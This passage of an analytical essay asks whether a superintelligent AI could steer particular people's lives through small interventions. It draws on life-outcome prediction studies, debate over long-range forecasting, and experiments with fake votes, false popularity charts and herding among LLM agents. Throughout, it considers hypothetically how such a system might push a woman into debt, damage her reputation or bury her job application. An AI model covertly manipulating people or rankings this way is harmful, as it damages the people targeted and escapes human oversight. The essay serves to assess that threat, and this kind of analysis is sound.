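| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | The worst answer available about her relationship with her mother was "not very close" |

A superintelligent system with access to the families' messages could have known about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother. It would have had more trouble foreseeing the death in Bella's case, which came years after the period the forecast was based on and surprised the family too.

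Charles's story comes closest to steering by small events. A change of room may have lowered his grades by 1.4 points, and a system could perhaps have arranged something similar. The drop was large but lasted only one term, because his mother noticed and banned him from working downstairs.

These explanations all come from looking back. Nobody tested whether other children with the same predicted grades did badly when they moved to the basement, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the surprises. They also didn't find a short list of missing variables that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

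### Broad outcomes and exact ones

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study up to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

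Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, and 0.53 for household income. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone. An adult woman's finances may therefore be among the more predictable parts of a life, presumably because people's incomes often stay close to their earlier levels.

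The results also bear on the difference between steering someone to a broad outcome and bringing about a particular event. Cantrell and colleagues expected a general experience to be easier to predict than a specific one, because chance variations in the details should cancel out. Composite measures, such as a hardship score that averages 11 questions on topics such as hunger and unpaid bills, had a higher median R² than the other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), though both figures are low and the two groups overlap a lot. None of the outcomes was as specific as signing a certain loan on a certain day.

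The complex models predicted only slightly better than a model that used just the most closely related variable, with a median gain in R² of 0.01. A model with two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at nine, nearly matched even the best models for height at 15, which had seemed to be an exception.

A small sample may explain part of this. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 of the families and kept the rest for a final check. They also used standard machine-learning methods and leave open how well newer AI would do.

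### Early deaths in Denmark

Denmark's national registers hold far more data. They cover about six million people and record the day of events such as diagnoses, job changes and house moves. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used the registers to build a model called life2vec. They turned each person's records into a sequence resembling a text, with each event as a sentence, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on these sequences.

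Using records from 2008 to 2015, the life2vec model predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correction accounts for people whose fate is unknown, for example because they emigrated. Life2vec's score was 11% better than those of the other models tested, which included actuarial life tables and simpler neural networks.

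News reports often gave the accuracy as 78%. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* explains why such a figure is hard to interpret. Few people of this age die within four years, so a forecast that everyone will survive is already very accurate.

When deaths are rare, a model can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of the deaths it predicts. Suppose, hypothetically, that 150 of 10,000 people die, and a model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It will predict death for 117 people who die and 2,167 who survive. Only about 5% of those predicted to die will do so, although that is more than three times the average risk.

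Savcisens and colleagues present their result as a contrast to the Fragile Families Challenge. The contrast holds only to some extent, because they predicted a different outcome, early death, over four years instead of six. Many early deaths presumably follow illnesses that were already in the hospital records, while there may be fewer signs of an eviction or job loss so far ahead.

### Births in the Netherlands

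*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 147 researchers used several kinds of model to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers covering about six million people, and the other came from a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people.

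The best model trained on the registers identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its predicted births were correct. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of its predicted births were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.59 for the register model and 0.76 for the survey model. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but the register model also did worse when the researchers tested both on the same people.

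The survey's main advantage was that it included questions about whether and when people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answers to these questions scored 0.64. A system that reads a woman's messages might also learn her plans, which could be more informative than years of tax and employment records.

In the register contest, a version of life2vec and a large language model both scored 0.57, slightly below the best decision-tree model. These entries date from 2024, so they show little about the best AI of late 2026.

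Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any model could reach. They simulated people who acted consistently on their plans, so only chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure could cause errors. Even a model that knew everyone's age, plans and partnership status scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey. Better biological measurements might reduce some of this uncertainty, but chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner, would add more.

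A more capable system may have considerable room to improve on 0.76 before it reaches this ceiling. More records of the same kind would probably not be enough, since the register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people.

### Newer language models

*LifeSentence* (2026) gives more reason not to treat the older scores as a limit. It describes a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people, roughly a fifteenth as many as life2vec used. The model outperformed traditional models across 18 kinds of task. Users can ask it in ordinary language to write out all the events in a person's life until retirement.

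Language models can also find information in material that older methods had trouble using. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. A superintelligence could presumably learn something from nearly everything a person had written.

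But better forecasts of how much education people will get, or who will die early, are still forecasts of broad outcomes. For the strongest form of the steering claim to hold, the system would also need to foresee particular meetings and decisions.

### Whether intelligence helps over long horizons

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that intelligence matters less for long-term goals because forecasting has limits. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill and data up to a point, beyond which even the most sophisticated forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb.

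Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters and advises them to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those where nothing beats guessing, and to concentrate on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage in that middle range. They therefore think an AI engineer would outperform human engineers by more than an AI chief executive would outperform human chief executives.

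The cited Swedish data come from army entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the men in each occupation scored.

| Occupation | Cognitive score above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
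| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

If intelligence were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

The chief executives' scores fit the argument poorly. Managing more people should make the future harder to predict, so on this argument one would expect scores to fall as firms get larger. Instead they rise, and those who run the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. The table also compares only humans, so it provides little evidence about a system far outside the human range.

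Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, offer another explanation for the scores: firms may accept somewhat less intelligence in chief executives to get other qualities the job may need, such as charisma. They also object that time alone is the wrong measure, because predictability depends on how chaotic or complex the system is. Eclipses, for example, can be predicted much further ahead than the path of a pinball.

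They also question whether long-range forecasting needs less skill. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is hard, so a more intelligent forecaster could still do better. That advantage may shrink, but the argument doesn't show that it falls close to zero.

The life-outcome studies give both sides some support. Over six years, thousands of models predicted barely better than a single variable did, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but the Dutch contest suggests present methods are well short of the limit of what can be predicted. Cantrell and colleagues think accuracy probably declines as forecasts reach further ahead, because small differences between people have time to widen and unexpected events can intervene. The rate of decline is still unknown.

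An AI needs to find only one elaborate plan that works, as a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected. But the AI must also recognise that plan among all the ones that would fail, which requires the long-range forecasting that is in dispute.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Forecasts like these could help a system shift the odds. It could find the women with a 17% risk of debt and send them expensive loan offers, while skipping those with a 3% risk. The forecasts give weaker support to the claim that it could steer one particular woman to a broad outcome. They might show that she is already close to debt, but the system would still have to work out what would push her into it. They give no support to the claim that it could ensure a particular event happens.

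Even a perfect forecast of a person's debt might not show which small act would change it. The four-variable model in the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, relied on facts such as the mother's education and marital status at the child's birth, which a wrong-number call years later could not alter.

A variable that a system could alter may predict debt without causing it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have insecure jobs, and 30% of them fall into debt. The other 800 have secure jobs, and 5% of them fall into debt. Irregular shifts make the women with insecure jobs more likely to miss trains, so 100 of the 200 often miss one, compared with 100 of the 800. Suppose also that missing a train has no effect on anyone's finances.

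| | Women | In debt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often miss trains | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Seldom miss trains | 800 | 65 | 8.1% |

Missed trains help predict debt here, since the women who often miss them are twice as likely to fall into it. But a system that made more women miss their trains would not put more of them into debt, because their jobs cause both problems. It would avoid this mistake if it knew about their jobs, but another cause could always be missing from its records.

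*LifeSentence* also presents its model as a tool for exploring what-if questions, but models like it have the same difficulty. If someone adds a missed train to a woman's history and has the model continue it, the continuation may end in debt because people with such histories often had insecure jobs. The continuation describes what tends to follow missed trains in the records, which may differ from what would happen if somebody delayed her on purpose.

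Small events may still matter when forecasts are poor. If a woman's income six years from now were perfectly predictable from her past, a missed train could hardly change it. Chance events can make a difference in the unpredictable part of her life, as the basement did for Charles, but that is also where the system can least predict the effects of its own interventions.

Lundberg and colleagues advise officials to focus less on the accuracy of the predictions they use and more on whether the resulting decisions improve people's lives. A social worker may know that a family is likely to face eviction without knowing whether a grant or a call to the landlord would prevent it. A system trying to cause the eviction would have the same problem. It would have to learn which acts affect the outcome, either from experiments or from a good understanding of causes.

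## Online votes and song charts: small interventions that tilt social outcomes

Experiments that show which small acts change an outcome are easy to run online. A researcher can add one vote to thousands of randomly chosen comments, leave thousands of others alone and compare how the two groups do. Because the comments are chosen at random, a lasting difference between the groups must come from the added vote.

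### One vote on a comment

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Social influence bias* (2013). They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

According to MIT News, the next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. The comment's final rating was 25% higher on average, and it was 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. The effect appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT.

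A false down-vote had no such lasting effect. Some people followed it and others corrected it, and on average the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

Casting one vote takes almost no effort, but the researchers' vote equaled about a third of the votes that the average comment received from everyone else. Users rated the comments about 308,000 times in all, or roughly three times per comment, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

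In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit. An early up-vote raised a post's average final score by 11% and made the post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. An up-vote on a comment had no clear effect on its average score. A down-vote lowered the average score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, and unlike in the earlier experiment, later votes did not offset the drop.

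The two sites display comments differently, which may explain the disagreement. The first site listed comments by age, while Reddit puts those with the best votes on top and shows only 200 by default. In a long discussion, one down-vote can hide a comment from people who would have countered it with up-votes.

The averages also make it hard to see how little happened to most posts. More than half ended with a score of 2 or less, and the up-vote had most of its effect on posts that were already doing well.

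*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a Facebook experiment that found an effect of similar relative size. Placing two comments under a post raised later engagement with it by 13%. The absolute gain was 0.065 percentage points, or six to seven extra responses for every 10,000 opportunities to respond.

### Eight copies of one music market

A vote experiment can't show how the same comment would have fared if history had run again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to rerunning history in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

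Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used these visitors' downloads to measure each song's quality. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and received about 700 randomly assigned people. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded songs at the top.

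In both experiments, a song's share of the downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between two groups of people who chose alone. Popular songs also got a larger share of the downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller one, than when people chose alone. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, because even a song that was likely to do well did not always become a huge hit.

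Salganik and colleagues conclude that learning more about the songs or the participants would not be enough to remove this unpredictability. That is right for information about the participants as a group, because the groups were alike. It is less certain for a system that knew each visitor personally and knew who would arrive first. Such a system would have to predict a series of individual choices, many of them nearly evenly balanced, and the first few would matter most. Each world had only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, or around 20 per song, so a few early visitors with unusual taste could change the chart.

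### A chart turned upside down

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the researchers showed people a false chart. It inverted the songs' true popularity, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. This was a much larger intervention than one vote because it changed the apparent standing of nearly every song.

For many songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered from starting at the bottom. A later reanalysis of the original Music Lab data, described in a 2026 paper by Hashemi and colleagues, also found that the chart rankings matched song quality more closely as downloads accumulated.

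*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) helps explain the recovery. It divides each download into two decisions, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it afterwards. Popularity affected only the decision to listen, so a false chart could make people listen to a bad song but didn't make them more likely to download it once they had heard it.

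### How copying enlarges a lead

The experiments suggest the following process.

1. Someone chooses an item, and its visible count or rank goes up.
2. More of the people who come later notice it and try it.
3. Some of them choose it too, which raises its count again.
4. Others try it and turn it down, or deliberately vote against the trend, which pulls it back.

The first three steps can be worked out exactly in a simple model. Two equally good songs start with one download each. Each new visitor downloads one of them, choosing each song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, and the first song's final share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

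Now suppose a system adds one false download to the first song before anyone arrives. The chance that this song ends up ahead rises from 50% to

1 − (1/2)² = 75%.

The same false download does less if it comes later:

| Real downloads of each song when the false one is added | Chance that the favoured song ends up ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 53% |

A push on a storm can come too early to be useful, but here the best time is the very beginning.

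Even then, the favoured song loses in one world out of four, although the system knows the rule exactly and has chosen the best moment to intervene. To predict which worlds, it would have to know what the first few visitors will do. A system that could keep adding downloads whenever its song fell behind would do far better, for the same reason that repeated correction held the metal ribbon on its orbit.

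The fourth step can be slow. Suppose 30% of the people who try song A download it, compared with 20% for song B, and that people try each song in proportion to its downloads. B has a false lead of 100 downloads to 10. On average, A catches up when both have about 10,000, because A has then grown a thousandfold and B a hundredfold:

10 × 10³ = 100 × 10² = 10,000.

A Music Lab world would have closed long before that. Real visitors don't copy in exact proportion to the counts, so correction may be faster, but the example shows how the better option can eventually win yet still lose every contest that ends early.

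### AI agents that copy one another

Software increasingly makes such choices, and it may copy others more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated Music Lab with 13 language models in place of the teenagers. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

Agents who could see earlier recommendations chose differently from agents judging alone. The average difference was about nine times as large as among the human visitors when the songs were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first. Later choices also did less to correct the AI charts than the human ones. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its quality did for all 13 models.

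The comparison with humans is rough because the people heard music and could listen to as many songs as they wanted. More capable models copied less, and under the stronger influence, three of them produced charts slightly more predictable than the human ones.

A newer model could still be easily influenced by what others appeared to have chosen. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, asked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which of 114 economics papers they would read in full. Some papers, picked at random from those of middling appeal, started with five false selections. The next ten agents chose them 60% of the time, compared with 14% when the same papers started at zero.

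That is a far larger effect than any of the human vote experiments found. But the false selections stood out because every other paper in the group had none at first. In a separate experiment without false selections, agents who saw each other's choices ranked the papers almost exactly as agents choosing alone did, though they concentrated on a smaller set of shared favourites. Early luck still mattered. When a paper did ten percentage points better than expected among a group's first ten agents, it did about three points better among the rest. When agents chose alone, there was almost no such difference.

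### An average effect and a particular person

The votes described so far affected songs, comments and papers. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, measured how one vote affected a person's later behaviour. In 2022, they gave random up-votes to questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and followed 22,856 of the people who had posted questions. Nobody could see who had voted or knew about the experiment.

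Among people whose question received a vote from the researchers, 18.4% answered somebody else's question in the next four weeks, compared with 16.3% of those whose question did not. A second vote had no further effect. The difference was still detectable after twelve weeks. Part of it arose because the vote moved the question up the site's rankings, which made a stranger more likely to answer it, and people who had received help were more likely to help others.

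This is about as close as any experiment has come to the wrong-number call. A trivial, anonymous event that seemed ordinary to the people it happened to changed what some of them did weeks later. In a separate experiment that Wachs and colleagues describe, random up-votes on people's answers raised their later answering by 15%, so the first result is probably not a fluke.

It also shows what an average leaves out. Assume for simplicity that the vote put nobody off. Out of 1,000 people who get one:

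| What the person does | People |
|---|---|
| Answers a question with or without the vote | 163 |
| Answers only because of the vote | 21 |
| Doesn't answer either way | 816 |

The vote changes the behaviour of 21 of the 1,000 people. Even afterwards, nobody can tell from the experiment who they are. If a particular woman gets a vote and then answers a question, the chance that the vote was responsible is 21/184, or about 11%. If the vote also discouraged some people, it changed the behaviour of more people than the table shows, and they would be even harder to identify.

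A system could use this result to get more answers on Stack Overflow by giving everyone a vote. But if it needed one particular woman to answer one question, it could infer only that a vote would raise her chances by about two percentage points, assuming she is typical. More data about her might improve that estimate, within the limits that studies of life histories have found. To be confident about her, the system would need to know that she was one of the 21, which depends on what she would do both with and without the vote.

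### A job application, a reputation and a first meeting

Suppose the woman applies for a job through a website that shows employers how many other employers have shortlisted each candidate, and a system adds one false shortlisting to her profile. If this raised her chance of an interview by a quarter, the same proportion by which an up-vote raised the ratings of comments, a 10% chance would become 12.5%. One in 40 such applicants would then get an interview because of the system.

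The real effect could be much smaller, because an employer has more reason to read an application carefully than a user has to think about a comment. A single manager may also make the decision, with no crowd to amplify the push. But no crowd would correct it either, and employers seldom reconsider candidates they have rejected. If employers leave the screening to AI agents that can see each other's ratings, the false shortlisting might have a considerably larger effect.

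Her reputation is more open to influence through copying, since many people form an opinion of her over the years and hear what others think. But they also have time to find out that a rumour is false. Watts described the correction of down-votes in the comment experiment as "friends" stepping in, which they can only do if they see the attack. The Reddit result suggests that a system trying to harm her would do better to make her work harder to find than to criticise it openly.

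A small intervention is amplified least in a first meeting, because the meeting involves two people and happens once. A system might arrange for a woman to see a certain man's profile on a dating site. But whether she likes him is more like deciding to download a song after hearing it, and the Music Lab charts did not affect that decision.

A system that controlled one of these websites would have much more power than one that could only add a vote. It could put a woman's job application at the bottom of every employer's list, show any counts it chose and change them as the results came in. She would probably think she had been unlucky. But anyone who decides what a site's users see has this power, including a human manager. The system would not need to predict where a chance event would lead, because it would decide her place itself each time an employer opened the list. Its power would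 also be limited to the website, so if her brother handed her application to the hiring manager, her place on the list would no longer matter.
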